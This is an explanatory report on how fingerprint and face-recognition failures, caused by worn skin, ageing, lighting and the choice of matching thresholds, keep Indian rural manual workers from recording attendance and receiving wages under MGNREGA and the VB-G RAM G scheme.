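# Biometric Recognition Failures Among Manual Workers and Access to Wages

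## How does a wage come to depend on a fingerprint or a face?

Biometric recognition means identifying people automatically by features of the body, most often fingerprints, irises or the face. Employers and governments use it to record attendance, to register people for benefits and to hand out cash. When the equipment fails to recognise someone who did the work, she can lose the day's pay or wait a long time for it. Manual workers are especially at risk because hard labour wears down the skin of the fingers, and a worksite in a field has uneven light and often no phone signal.

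Much of the evidence comes from India's rural employment guarantee. The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 (MGNREGA) guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid unskilled manual work a year if its adults asked for it. On 1 July 2026 a new law, the Viksit Bharat – Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, or VB-G RAM G, replaced it and raised the guarantee to 125 days. The scheme's identity checks use Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) links to a person's fingerprints, irises and face photograph. By July 2024, India had issued more than 1.38 billion of these numbers, and people were using them for about 1.5 billion authentications a month, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI expands Aadhaar authentication to private sector for public interest services*.

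### From job card to cash

For example, a woman in her fifties who digs and carries earth for a village pond has her identity checked by a person or a database at six points in the process of getting paid. Three of these checks involve her body: when she registers, every day at the worksite, and when she withdraws cash from a local agent. The other three compare one record with another.

**The job card and e-KYC.** The worker's household registers with the gram panchayat, the elected village council, by giving names, ages and an address. The council issues a job card, which household members need in order to ask for work. She must then complete e-KYC, a one-time electronic check that links her entry on the card to her Aadhaar number. A local official takes a live image of her and sends it to be compared with her Aadhaar record. The Bengali daily Sangbad Pratidin (2026) reported that officials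 made face verification compulsory in West Bengal's statewide e-KYC drive in June 2026 and gave corruption as the reason.

It is a little unclear what a failed e-KYC check prevents a worker from doing. The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) published two documents on the same day in May 2026. According to the official answers in PIB's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026), old job cards stay valid for workers who have completed e-KYC. The longer backgrounder, PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), adds that officials must not deny anyone work "merely due to pending e-KYC", and that workers can complete the check at the worksite. This helps workers who never had the chance to complete e-KYC more than those who tried and did not match.

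**The request for work and the attendance register.** She asks for work orally, on a paper form or online, and the council has 15 days to provide it. If it does not, the state government owes her an unemployment allowance. The request involves no biometric scan. Once officials assign her to the pond, her name goes on the muster roll, the attendance register for that worksite. The Ministry of Rural Development's *NREGASoft* (2024), a brochure on the database behind MGNREGA, lists the steps in order: job card, demand for work, approval of the work, allocation, muster roll, wage list, payment order. Each step draws on the one before it, so a worker whose name is missing from the muster roll cannot appear on the wage list.

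**Attendance.** At the pond a supervisor, known as a mate, opens the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS) on a phone. Under MGNREGA the mate took two photographs of the workers a day, each stamped with the time and location. The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament in *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025) that 95% of attendance in that financial year had gone through the app. Such a photograph shows that people were at a worksite but does not by itself establish who they were. Since 1 July 2026 the rule has been face authentication, in which software compares the worker's live face with the stored record of the one person she claims to be.

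If that comparison fails and nobody uses an exception, the mate cannot mark her present and the day is left out of the later steps toward payment. A biometric error does the most damage here because this check recurs every working day and every later step depends on it. PIB lists the grounds for an exception as poor or absent network, technical issues, device problems and "other exceptional circumstances". The list does not separately name a face that fails to match, though that could presumably count as a technical issue. An upgraded version of the app, which the rural development minister launched on 23 October 2026, includes an alternative for older and disabled workers, according to the Hindi daily Nai Dunia (2026).

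Before she is paid, staff close the muster roll, verify it, and measure and value the earth the workers have moved, according to Vikaspedia's *FAQs on payment of wages*, on a government information portal. Since the October 2026 upgrade, software also compares attendance photographs with one another and flags those that look suspicious or have been used before, and officials hold back the wage list and the payment order until they have verified the entries, according to the agency report in Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026). Her wage can now be held up if her face doesn't match her stored record closely enough in the morning, or if the software flags her photograph days later, when she is no longer there to object.

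**The payment order.** Local officials turn the wage list into a Funds Transfer Order (FTO), an electronic instruction that two of them sign. In *Heavy Wait* (2021), LibTech India, a group of researchers who study the scheme's payments, calls everything up to the sending of the signed order Stage 1 and the transfer of money to the worker Stage 2. The central government once argued that its responsibility ended with the second signature. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that the government must transfer Stage 2 wages immediately or pay compensation (quoted in LibTech India 2021). The check at this point is on the worker's data: her name, Aadhaar number and account. If any of these is wrong, the payment bounces, and she may not learn why. The government's public tracking page, PFMS's *Know MGNREGA FTO Status*, refers people to the bank when a debit still shows as pending.

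The Aadhaar-Based Payment System (ABPS), which the Ministry of Rural Development usually calls the Aadhaar Payment Bridge System (APBS), then routes the money. The payment instruction carries the worker's Aadhaar number but no account number. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's retail payment networks, keeps a directory that pairs each Aadhaar number with one bank, and that bank credits the account it has linked to the number. The worker does not have to be present or give a fingerprint. The credit fails if the directory has no entry for her or if the linked account has closed. If she has since linked her number to a different bank, the money goes to an account she does not expect. The ministry told Parliament in *Aadhaar-Based Payment System under MGNREGS* (2024) that officials could use an ordinary transfer to her account number when an ABPS payment failed,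 and that nobody could refuse her work on account of ABPS.

Once a worker's wage is in her bank account, the bank may still be a long bus ride away. Many villages have an agent with a handheld device who pays out cash through the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS). The worker gives her Aadhaar number and the name of her bank, then presses a finger to the reader or looks into a camera where the agent has one. UIDAI compares the sample with her record. If they match, her bank debits the account and the agent gives her the cash. Otherwise the money stays in her account, and she can try again, find another agent or travel to the branch. MGNREGA guidance allowed cash wages where banks and post offices were sparse, with state approval and, if possible, a video recording, according to Vikaspedia.

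People often confuse ABPS and AePS because the names are so similar, including in arguments about policy. ABPS deposits money into an account and uses Aadhaar only to identify where the money should go. AePS handles withdrawals and uses Aadhaar to check the person's biometrics. A worn fingerprint therefore cannot block an ABPS credit, but it can block an AePS withdrawal from the same account.

The law sets a deadline for part of this chain. The scheme must pay within fifteen days of the muster roll closing, and after that it owes the worker 0.05% of the unpaid wages for each day of delay. For six days' work at, say, 300 rupees a day, that comes to 0.9 rupees a day. The percentage applies only to wages that the records show as due, so a worker whom the mate never marked present is owed nothing for the delay, however long the dispute lasts.

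### Three faults with one name

When something goes wrong along this chain, the worker often hears that "the Aadhaar is not working". That phrase can mean at least three different faults, and each needs a different repair.

A biometric mismatch occurs when the live finger or face does not resemble the stored record closely enough, even though the equipment and network are working. It can happen during e-KYC, when attendance is recorded, or during an AePS withdrawal. The worker can try another finger, wipe the lens, stand in the shade, or have UIDAI update her record.

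A faulty link between Aadhaar and a bank account is a clerical problem. A bank clerk may have entered the number wrongly or never passed the link on to the payments corporation, or the directory may still list an account the worker no longer uses. The fault stops her wages from being credited, even if her attendance record is perfect. Scanning her finger again will not help, because only the bank and the payments corporation can fix the link.

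Network and device failures, such as a missing phone signal, a server outage or a flat battery, are unrelated to the worker's body or records. For attendance, the ministry offers an offline mode, in which the mate records it at the worksite and uploads it once the phone has a connection.

The pattern of failure often indicates its cause. A network outage stops everyone at the worksite at once, then ends. A biometric mismatch tends to affect the same few people repeatedly. An incorrect bank link affects one person's payments every time until somebody corrects it. Complaints and statistics rarely distinguish between these causes. *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, a national platform of workers' groups and unions, objected that facial-recognition attendance was shutting workers out. That complaint could cover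 faces that did not match as well as phones that did not connect. Both problems deprive a worker of the day's wage, but better matching software would fix only the mismatches.

### What the machine compares

A biometric check begins with enrolment, long before the person reaches the worksite. An operator captures the person's fingerprints, irises and face, and software reduces each image to a template, a set of numbers that describes its distinctive features. If the person's finger ridges are too faint to yield a template, this is called a failure to enrol, and later checks have no usable fingerprint record to match.

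Authentication is one-to-one matching. The worker claims to be a particular person, and the software compares her only with that person's record. At enrolment, UIDAI instead searches one face against many to stop people from obtaining a second number. The search for reused attendance photographs also covers many images.

At each check, the sensor first has to capture a usable sample. If the face is blurred or the finger is too dry to register, the result is a failure to acquire, and no comparison takes place. If the sample is usable, the software turns it into a template and computes a similarity score. Because no two captures of the same finger are identical, someone has to choose a threshold, the score a sample must reach for the system to accept it. That choice leads to two kinds of error. The system makes a false match when it accepts someone other than the enrolled person, and a false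 non-match when it rejects the enrolled person.

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Suppose, for example, that the scores run from 0 to 100, and engineers test the system with 1,000 attempts by genuine workers and 1,000 by impostors.

| Threshold | Genuine attempts rejected | Impostor attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 60 | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

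In testing, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 triples false rejections and cuts false acceptances to a tenth. A worksite that checks 50 workers twice a day, six days a week, makes 600 checks a week. If six of those checks involve impostors, the system wrongly rejects about 12 genuine attempts a week at a threshold of 50 and about 36 at 60. The higher threshold stops one additional impostor roughly every 18 weeks, so there are about 440 extra false rejections for each extra impostor stopped. If one attempt in ten came from an impostor, that figure would fall to 40. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how common fraud is and how much harm each kind of error does, neither of which can be determined from the match scores.

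A rejected worker can usually try again, so some of the 36 will get through, although someone with worn fingers is likely to fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first. No threshold protects against a photograph of the right worker held up to the camera, because the photograph closely matches her face. Designers therefore add liveness detection, which looks for signs, such as a blink, that a living person is in front of the camera.

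In Aadhaar authentication, UIDAI does the matching and returns only a yes or a no. The worker, the mate and the cash agent don't see the match score, so they cannot tell how close a failed attempt came to passing.

### How the checks accumulated

None of this was part of the scheme at the start. The government added the checks one at a time over about fifteen years.

- **2005:** Parliament passes MGNREGA. The guarantee begins in 200 districts the following year and later extends to all of rural India.
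- **2009–2010:** The government sets up UIDAI, which issues the first Aadhaar numbers in September 2010.
- **2021:** The Ministry of Rural Development introduces NMMS.
- **January 2023:** NMMS becomes compulsory, except for works on an individual beneficiary's own property. The ministry has given Parliament two different starting dates, 1 January and 23 January.
- **1 January 2024:** ABPS becomes compulsory for wages.
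- **November 2025:** e-KYC becomes compulsory for workers.
- **December 2025:** The government introduces the VB-G RAM G bill on the 16th, by the summary in PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, and Parliament passes it the same month.
- **1 July 2026:** The new law takes effect across rural India, with face-authenticated attendance.
- **23 October 2026:** The minister launches the upgraded NMMS.

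Nitnaware reported that, according to the Sangharsh Morcha, the government published draft rules on 23 May 2026 and took comments until 21 June, ten days before the law came into force.

### The government's reasons

Ministers have defended the checks by pointing to ghost workers, leakage and late payment. A ghost worker is a name on the muster roll for which nobody worked, either because the person does not exist or because a real cardholder stayed at home while someone claimed the wage. Leakage is the wider term for public money that goes to people not entitled to it. The minister of state for rural development told Parliament in July 2026 that total spending under the new scheme should exceed 1.51 trillion rupees in the financial year, according to IANS's *Wages credited directly under VB-G RAM G scheme* (2026). Leakage of one per cent would amount to about 15 billion rupees.

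On leakage, the ministry told Parliament in 2024 that Aadhaar authentication ensures that "only legitimate beneficiaries with verified identities receive wages". PIB says the new law's systems are meant to provide "accurate verification of workers, functionaries and transactions" and reduce duplication. The rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, said at the launch of the new app that complaints of fake attendance and of wage claims in other people's names had made stronger verification necessary.

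The opposition agrees that fake attendance happens. Three days before that launch, Jairam Ramesh of the Congress party alleged that the new scheme's records in Beed, a drought-hit district of Maharashtra, listed people as employed who were absent from the worksites (Mehta, 2026, *'Surgical Strike On Rural Safety Net'*). The allegation comes from a political opponent, but if it is right, fraud was still happening more than three months after face authentication became mandatory.

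The argument about timely payment mostly concerns paperwork. The ministry explained in 2024 that payments went astray when workers changed bank accounts and programme officers did not update the records; an Aadhaar number stays the same when the account changes. In 2025 it claimed that NMMS let staff generate wage lists and payment orders on the day they captured attendance, which had taken longer with paper registers. Since the October 2026 upgrade, however, officials hold those lists and orders until they have verified the entries, which slows payment. The delay may be a reasonable trade-off for catching fraud, but it also affects workers whose entries are honest.

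Each check is also meant to prevent a different kind of theft. e-KYC is meant to catch invented people and duplicate cards, both among the ministry's stated reasons for deleting job cards. Face authentication at the worksite is meant to catch claims for real cardholders who stayed at home. ABPS is meant to stop wages from being diverted to another account, and the fingerprint check at the cash agent's counter is meant to stop strangers from withdrawing a worker's money. None of these checks can detect an official who overstates how much earth the workers moved, which still requires someone to measure the pond.

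## Why do fingerprint readers reject people who work with their hands?

Rural workers in India now use fingerprint readers mainly at the last step of payment, when they withdraw their wages from a cash agent. In its *Advisory regarding strengthening of authentication success rate for biometric authentication transactions* (2022), UIDAI reported that fingerprints accounted for 98% of all biometric authentication through Aadhaar in August 2022 and acknowledged that some residents were having trouble using them.

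Manual work damages the skin that the reader has to capture. The fingerprint may then differ from the one UIDAI recorded years earlier, though it rarely disappears altogether. The matching software cannot distinguish a changed print from a stranger's.

### From the glass to the score

A fingertip has raised ridges, less than a millimetre wide, with valleys between them. A worker using an ordinary optical reader presses her finger to a glass plate. Only the ridges touch the glass, and a camera underneath records the ridges and valleys as dark and light lines. The image gets worse if the ridges are low or touch the glass unevenly.

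Handling bricks, rope, stone and tools wears down the ridges of a fingerprint. Wet cement is gritty and strongly alkaline, so it scrapes and burns the skin, and lime is also caustic. Detergents strip the skin of oil and leave it dry and cracked. Dry ridges touch the glass only in spots, which breaks the lines into dots, and sometimes the reader does not respond at all, which is called a failure to acquire. *Biometrics for Child Vaccination and Welfare* (2015) reports that young children's dry fingers often failed to trigger the reader until researchers moistened them with wet wipes. The researchers also had to dry wet thumbs, because water fills the valleys between ridges and makes neighbouring lines run together. Calluses do not flatten against the glass, so the reader may capture only part of the print.

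The software then separates the finger from the background, estimates which way the ridges run at each point, converts the image to black and white, and thins each ridge to a single line. It then finds the minutiae on these lines, which are the points where a ridge ends or splits. The template is largely a list of their positions and directions.

Wear removes some of a fingerprint's minutiae (ridge endings and forks), and cuts and cracks add false ones. A crack across eight ridges breaks each of them, so the software may record up to sixteen ridge endings that were not there at enrolment.

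To compare two prints, the software lines up the two lists and counts the points that match. One simple textbook score squares the number of matching points and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. Suppose UIDAI's record of a finger has 40 minutiae. At first, the cash agent's reader finds 38, of which 34 match, and the score is 34² / (40 × 38), or 0.76. After the worker has carried bricks for a month, the reader finds 30, but only 18 match, and the other 12 are cracks. The score falls to 18² / (40 × 30), or 0.27. If the threshold is 0.4, the finger that passed a month ago now fails. Commercial matchers use more complex formulas, but missing and false points lower their scores too.

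Some matchers also compare the small patch of skin around each point. *A Unified Model for Fingerprint Authentication and Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) examined pairs of prints from the same finger that its own system had rejected. The minutiae were in both images, but stretched skin and a difference in moisture had made the surrounding patches look different. Matchers that use the overall flow of the ridges handled these prints better, so whether a worn finger passes depends partly on which software the operator bought.

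### Wear that heals and damage that doesn't

The ridge pattern originates where the outer skin meets the layer beneath it. The outer skin constantly renews itself from below, so a finger rubbed smooth by work will usually show the same ridges again after some weeks of rest. A burn or cut that reaches the deeper layer leaves a scar that permanently interrupts the pattern.

Even temporary wear can keep causing rejections, because the ridges recover only if the wear stops. A mason whose fingers would heal in a month may never get a month off, and his prints are then worn at every check. A farm labourer's prints may be clear in the slack season and faint after the harvest. If she enrolled in one season and withdraws cash in the other, the two images can differ a good deal even though her hands have no permanent damage.

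Fingerprint readers can also reject people whose ridges have grown back. In *Capecitabine-Associated Loss of Fingerprints* (2017), the dermatologist Philip Cohen describes a 73-year-old woman who lost her prints while taking a cancer drug that inflames the hands. More than two years after she stopped taking it, her ridges had partly or wholly returned, but her fingertips were still pitted, peeling and creased, and her laptop still rejected her prints. The damage came from a drug rather than labour, but peeling and creases are common on labourers' hands too.

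The review *Adermatoglyphia* (Sarfraz, 2019) lists both normal ageing and repeated small abrasions at work among the causes of ridge loss. One patient pictured in the review is a 66-year-old man whose bank had begun to verify accounts biometrically. Repeated scans of his fingers produced no discernible pattern because the ridges in the centre of his thumbs had wasted away and the skin had split and creased.

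### Scoring the quality of a print

Engineers measure these problems with a quality score, which estimates how useful an image will be for recognition, not how clear it looks. *Biometric quality* (Bharadwaj, Vatsa and Singh, 2014) points out that a sample may have low quality "by its very nature", however well the operator captures it. The usual measure for fingerprints is NFIQ 2, free software that began as a project of the US standards institute NIST. It scores each image from 0 to 100, and higher scores predict fewer matching errors.

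Poor image quality mostly harms genuine users. With fewer reliable minutiae, a worker's finger scores lower against her own record, closer to the threshold. Comparisons between different people already score low, so poor quality lowers their scores less. If everyone faces the same threshold, people with faint prints therefore get more false non-matches. Some systems avoid some of these by refusing to compare any image below a minimum quality. The worker still leaves without her money, but the operator records a failure to acquire, which makes the false non-match rate look better than it otherwise would.

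Quality at enrolment matters just as much, because every later check uses that record. *India's Vanishing Fingerprints Put UID in Question* describes a woman named Batuli at an Aadhaar enrolment centre, where the equipment required a quality of 70%. The operator scanned her left hand four times, wiping it with a cloth between attempts, and every scan failed. If an operator stores a poor print from such a hand, even a perfect scan later will have little to match against.

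The best large study of fingerprint quality and age comes from a European Union agency that runs border and visa databases. In *A large-scale operational study of fingerprint quality and demographics*, Galbally, Cepilovs and colleagues (2024) analysed NFIQ 2 quality scores for 159,420 prints, covering all ten fingers of 15,942 visa applicants from 34 countries. Consular staff captured the prints between March and May 2022 on the same model of optical scanner. Quality stayed level from age 12 until about 45 to 50, then declined steadily, and was very poor above 65. An earlier European study of almost 500,000 prints had suggested the same curve but had no data for ages 26 to 64, which cover most of a working life.

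Galbally and colleagues attribute the decline to the skin, which becomes drier and less elastic with age and makes poorer contact with the glass. They also found that men scored 59 on average and women 49. They think women score lower because their ridges are finer and closer together, while scanners and software work best on the fingers of adult men, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a woman in her fifties is at a disadvantage because of both her age and her sex, even before work wears down her fingerprints.

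These results probably understate the problem for labourers. The applicants sat in offices with trained operators, who repeated poor captures up to three times and kept the best score for each finger. A cash agent in a village rarely has time for that. However, the researchers had no data on occupations or match results, so they could show that quality falls with age but not how many more people a system would reject as a result.

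### Measurements of working hands

In *On analysis of rural and urban Indian fingerprint images*, Puri, Narang and Tiwari (2010) of IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, compared fingerprints from rural and urban Indians. They concluded that existing systems could not perform acceptably on the rural prints and did better on the urban ones. They pointed to poor images and to worn and damaged patterns. This comparison can't isolate the effect of work, since the two groups may also differ in age, climate and skin care.

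Tiwari and Gupta (2014), in *Fingerprint Quality of Rural Population and Impact of Multiple Scanners on Recognition*, focused on people who did hard physical work. They collected 41,400 prints from 1,150 rural participants aged 18 to 70, using three scanners in two rounds two months apart. This design resembles real use more closely than a single session does, because people enrol on one device and later scan a more worn finger on another.

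A smaller test measured error rates for manual workers. For *Matching Fingerphotos to Slap Fingerprint Images*, Deb, Chugh and colleagues (2018) recruited 309 people in Rajasthan, mostly construction workers, farmers and domestic helpers. Seventy of them also used an ordinary contact reader. At a threshold that accepted one in 1,000 impostor comparisons, that reader wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine comparisons for the right thumb and 7.6% for the left index finger. Combining both thumbs and both index fingers lowered the rate to 1.45%. In a group of 70, one person whom the reader never recognised would be enough to produce that rate.

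Those rates look low for people with such jobs, partly because each person enrolled and was tested in the same session. The test therefore captures the effect of faint ridges but not of changes to the skin after enrollment.

Dermatologists have found much higher failure rates among people with diseased skin. Researchers in Malaysia recruited 100 patients with dermatitis on at least one thumb and 100 people with healthy fingers, and gave everyone three attempts with each thumb, according to Security Magazine's *Extreme Dry Skin Leads to Fingerprint ID Failures*. Twenty-seven of the patients failed, compared with two of those with healthy fingers. Healio (2012), a medical news service, reported that damaged ridges were associated with roughly four times the odds of failure. Broad and long white lines, which creases leave across a print, were associated with about eight times the odds, but thin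 lines were not associated with higher odds.

The 27% figure comes from clinic patients, so it is not an estimate for labourers in general. But hand dermatitis is partly an occupational disease. *New Optical Methods for Liveness Detection on Fingers* (Drahansky, Dolezel and colleagues, 2013) puts the prevalence of hand eczema at about 5.4%, with women affected twice as often as men. The most harmful exposures it lists are chemicals, water and detergents, dust and dry dirt, most of which are present on building sites and in kitchens.

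*Causes of adermatoglyphia* (Batool, Tariq and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 people whom Pakistan's national identity authority had sent to a Lahore hospital because it could not read their fingerprints. Housewives outnumbered labourers, 34 to 16. Changes due to old age accounted for 40 cases, all in people over 50, and chronic hand eczema for 38. Many of the rest were young people with inherited skin disorders who were applying for their first identity card. Because the study included only people whose prints could not be read, it cannot show how common the problem is.

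### Why a blank finger is rare

Few people lack fingerprints completely. Cohen cites a Lebanese survey of 145,660 people who applied for new identity papers, of whom 259, or about one in 560, had no fingerprints. Skin diseases caused a little over half of the cases, according to Sarfraz.

Poor prints are far more common. Olsen (2016) reports that about 11% of European visa applications with fingerprints failed the local quality check between October 2011 and June 2012. The two figures come from different populations and tests, but the gap is about sixtyfold. Wear is uneven, and may flatten the centre of a thumb but leave ridges around the edge, or damage four fingers and spare the rest. A doctor can still see fingerprints on such a hand, but a reader that captures only the middle of one thumb may find too little to match.

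People sometimes misread UIDAI's enrolment figures, which don't measure how often a fingerprint alone will match at a cash agent's counter. UIDAI (2012) analysed 84 million enrolments, reported a failure-to-enrol rate of 0.14%, and presented this as evidence that the technology worked in a country with many agricultural workers. But the system recorded irises as well as fingerprints, so a person with badly worn fingerprints could still enrol. An article in The Statesman quoted a much higher estimate for India, up to 15%, from a source who blamed manual labour. That estimate doesn't measure matching at the counter either.

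### Real fingers that look fake

A fingerprint can also fail before the reader compares it with a stored print. According to Drahansky and colleagues, a thief can copy someone's print in a few hours with a mould and some gelatin or latex, and most fingerprint readers of the time accepted such copies. Manufacturers responded by adding liveness detection.

Drahansky and colleagues built three such checks. The first measures the tiny movements that the pulse causes in the fingertip. The second relies on a live finger turning pale and its ridges spreading when the user presses it against glass. The third shines red, green and blue light on the skin and measures the reflected light. On a set of 150 prints, the third check wrongly rejected just under 2% of live fingers and accepted 10% of the fakes.

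Each of these checks relies on live skin behaving normally. Eczema and similar conditions change the skin's colour, stretch, thickness and blood flow, and the researchers warn that the checks may therefore classify a diseased finger as fake. Ink, chalk and some chemicals on the skin can upset the colour test. The pulse varies with exertion, and the two volunteers whose readings appear in the paper were rested and in their twenties. All of these checks are harder to apply to a labourer who has come straight from the worksite with lime on her hands.

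UIDAI has added two such checks in recent years. Business Standard's *UIDAI rolls out AI-based security mechanism for fingerprint authentication* reports that in February 2023 it introduced a machine-learning system that examines both the image of the finger and its minutiae. In 2025 it added Fake Finger Detection to the readers themselves, so that they reject suspected fakes during capture. UIDAI's *Biometric Devices* describes this as a way to prevent spoofing and reduce failures.

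A machine-learning spoof check learns from examples of real and fake fingers. A smooth, dry finger with faint ridges shares some features with a moulded copy, which also loses fine detail. Unless the training examples include plenty of labourers' hands, the software will probably make more mistakes with them. To find out, UIDAI would need to count the genuine manual workers whom the spoof check rejects separately from those whose prints fail to match. Updating a worker's Aadhaar record might fix a mismatch, but it can't fix a spoof rejection, because the spoof check examines only the finger on the reader.

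### Which remedies work?

The cheapest remedy is for each person to use the finger that best matches their record. UIDAI ran field trials with about 50,000 people before it relied widely on fingerprints, and a 2012 presentation hosted by NIST gives the results. In one trial, 3,000 people tried 27 combinations of reader and software under ordinary field conditions. On one scanner, with a threshold that would admit one impostor in 10,000, the system wrongly rejected 17.3% of attempts with the right index finger and 13.3% with the right thumb. The rate was 2% when people used their best-matching finger.

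To find a person's best finger, an operator has them try all ten once and compares each with the stored record. General rules about which finger to use are a poor substitute. Galbally and colleagues found that thumbs give the best images on average and little fingers the worst, and that right hands do better than left. Among the manual workers studied by Deb and colleagues, the right thumb and index finger together did better than the left pair on the contact reader, but the left pair did better in phone photographs. The best finger also depends on a person's scars and habits, so an agent who always asks for the thumb loses much of the benefit of choosing the finger individually.

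More attempts and a second finger help further. The presentation gives these rates of false rejection, averaged over the 14 better combinations of reader and software:

| Fingers used | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best finger | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Two best fingers | 1.5% (estimated) | 0.7% |

Retrying helps less than it would if failures were random. If each attempt with the best finger had an independent 4.9% chance of failing, only about 0.012% of people would fail three times in a row. The actual figure was around 200 times higher, so most repeated failures must come from the finger or the stored record.

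The table also omits the poorer-performing fingerprint readers and covers only the 98.2% of people whom fingerprints could verify at all. The other 1.87% had no finger, or pair of fingers, good enough for verification. Out of 1,000 people, about 19 could not use the system, and roughly seven more would fail after three attempts with two fingers. Further attempts would not help nearly three quarters of the people still locked out.

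In *Circular No. 09 of 2020*, UIDAI recommended both best-finger detection and two-finger checks. In a later written answer to the Parliament of India, the government said it was still "encouraging" organisations to use best-finger detection, which suggests that not all of them do.

The choice of fingerprint reader affects how many people are wrongly rejected. In July 2012, a government testing body had more than 5,000 residents of one Delhi neighbourhood try 36 combinations of sensor and software. According to STQC's *Summary of Performance Testing for Authentication Device (Finger Print Scanner) Certification*, two combinations wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of them and three rejected more than 2%. Because the same people used every device, the equipment accounts for this difference of at least fourfold. The low rates may not hold in villages.

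Galbally and colleagues recommend scanners with twice the usual resolution, and suggest contactless capture for older people so that their dry skin doesn't have to touch glass. Cheap contactless systems have done badly with manual workers, though the idea is plausible. Deb and colleagues tested two apps that photograph the finger with a phone costing less than $150. Even with four fingers combined, the better app rejected 4.2% of genuine comparisons and the other rejected 45%.

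Cleaning or moistening a finger helps if someone knows what is wrong. A dry finger needs moisture and a wet one needs wiping, and doing the opposite makes the image worse. *Image Quality Quantification for Fingerprints Using Quality-Impairment Assessment* describes software that tells dry, wet and partial prints apart, so an operator could give more specific instructions than "try again". The official advice reproduced in TaxGuru's *Aadhaar Authentication For Residents* is more general, suggesting that people clean the finger and the scanner, adjust the pressure, and try another finger. A ration dealer in Jharkhand, interviewed in The Wire's *Digital Exclusion Poor Elderly Face the Brunt of Aadhaar Based Authentication Errors*, rubbed hand sanitiser on people's fingers and tried each finger in turn, but still could not authenticate some of them. Sanitiser removes dirt, but its alcohol also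 dries the skin.

Treating the skin takes longer. Batool and colleagues prescribed moisturisers or steroid creams for six to eight weeks and then checked the prints again. They considered only 36 of 152 patients treatable. A labourer with eczema would also have to avoid whatever caused it, which may mean giving up the work that earns her wages.

Re-enrolling a worker's fingerprints helps when a finger has changed permanently but still has a readable pattern, as with a scar or gradual ageing. A UIDAI official in Ranchi told The Wire that fieldwork and carrying loads can erase or change fingerprints, and that residents should update their biometrics periodically. Indian MPs raised the same mismatch between labourers' hands and old records in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. But a worker who updates her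 record during the building season may replace a good print with a bad one. Updating after a few weeks' rest would make more sense, as would keeping the old record if the new one is worse.

None of this helps people with no usable fingerprints. The 2012 presentation concluded that the system would need iris recognition to include everyone, and UIDAI now promotes iris and face checks for people with worn fingerprints.

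## Why does face matching fail at outdoor worksites?

Face matching avoids the problem of worn fingerprints, and the mate already has a phone with a camera. But a face photographed in a field at noon can look very different from the same face photographed in an office. Compared pixel by pixel, two photographs of one woman in different light may differ more than photographs of two women in the same light.

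### From the camera to the score

The software first has to find a face in the picture by looking for an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. It draws a box around the face, then rotates and scales the boxed image so that the eyes sit at fixed points. If it finds no face, it prompts for another picture, and if it never finds one, the result is called a failure to acquire. Some commercial tools have missed Indian faces even in portraits. Biometric Update's *India trials biometric boarding* describes a test of four tools on photographs of Indian election candidates, in which Microsoft's missed just over 3% of the faces. Detection software has improved since that test in 2021, but faces are easier to detect in portraits than in worksite pictures.

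The next step is the liveness check, which often requires the person to blink. A common method divides the height of the eye opening by its width in each video frame. Suppose the ratio is about 0.30 for an open eye and 0.05 for a closed one, and the software counts a blink when the ratio falls below 0.15 and then rises above 0.20. If a worker is squinting into the sun, the ratio may never rise above 0.18, so the software never counts a blink. Drooping eyelids have the same effect.

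Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) describes a blink test that failed repeatedly in a dark room. Ghisi Devi, a bedridden former farm worker of about 90 in Rajasthan, had to prove she was alive to keep her pension. Her fingers were too bent for a fingerprint reader, so an activist held up a phone and asked her to blink. She was hard of hearing and couldn't follow, and the line around her face on the screen kept turning red. The check succeeded after her grandson carried her into the courtyard, in bright sun. The dark room, the missed instruction or both could have caused the earlier failures.

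Once a face passes the liveness check, a neural network converts it into a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs so that two pictures produce similar lists only when they show the same person. The software then compares the new list with the one from the reference photograph. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as a vector, multiplies the two number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

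A simplified example uses lists of only three numbers, in which the first two depend on the shape of the face and the third is affected by the lighting. A worker's reference list is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A good photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A photograph with a hard shadow across her face gives (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and the score drops to 0.384 + 0.216 = 0.60. (Each list has length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing.) With a threshold of 0.7, she passes with the first photograph and fails with the second. With a perfect network, the shadow would not change the list at all, and with a good one it changes the list only a little. If her reference photograph had the same shadow, the shadowed photograph would have scored 1.

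### What NMMS compares

Supervisors carry out e-KYC in the NMMS attendance app, according to Scroll's *27 lakh MGNREGA workers deleted between October 10 and November 14*. LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Reductions During the Aadhaar e-KYC Rollout* (2025) explains that this check also produces the reference photograph for attendance. The app compares daily photographs with this reference and records attendance only if the face matches.

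If that description still holds, age and lighting cause trouble at different points. At e-KYC, the software compares the worker's present face with an Aadhaar photograph that may be more than ten years old. At the worksite, it compares her face with a picture from 2025 or 2026, so ageing should matter much less there than light, dirt and the camera. But if the mate takes that reference photograph carelessly, at dusk or with the sun behind the worker, every later attendance check will compare her face with a poor picture.

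*NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA*, an article in The Wire by two LibTech researchers, describes a worker who may have had this problem. He had taken part in the programme for over a decade, and his e-KYC showed as complete. After face authentication was introduced, the app failed to match him with his stored image, and he could not work for three consecutive days. The repeated failures suggest a problem with the reference photograph or the matching rather than the signal.

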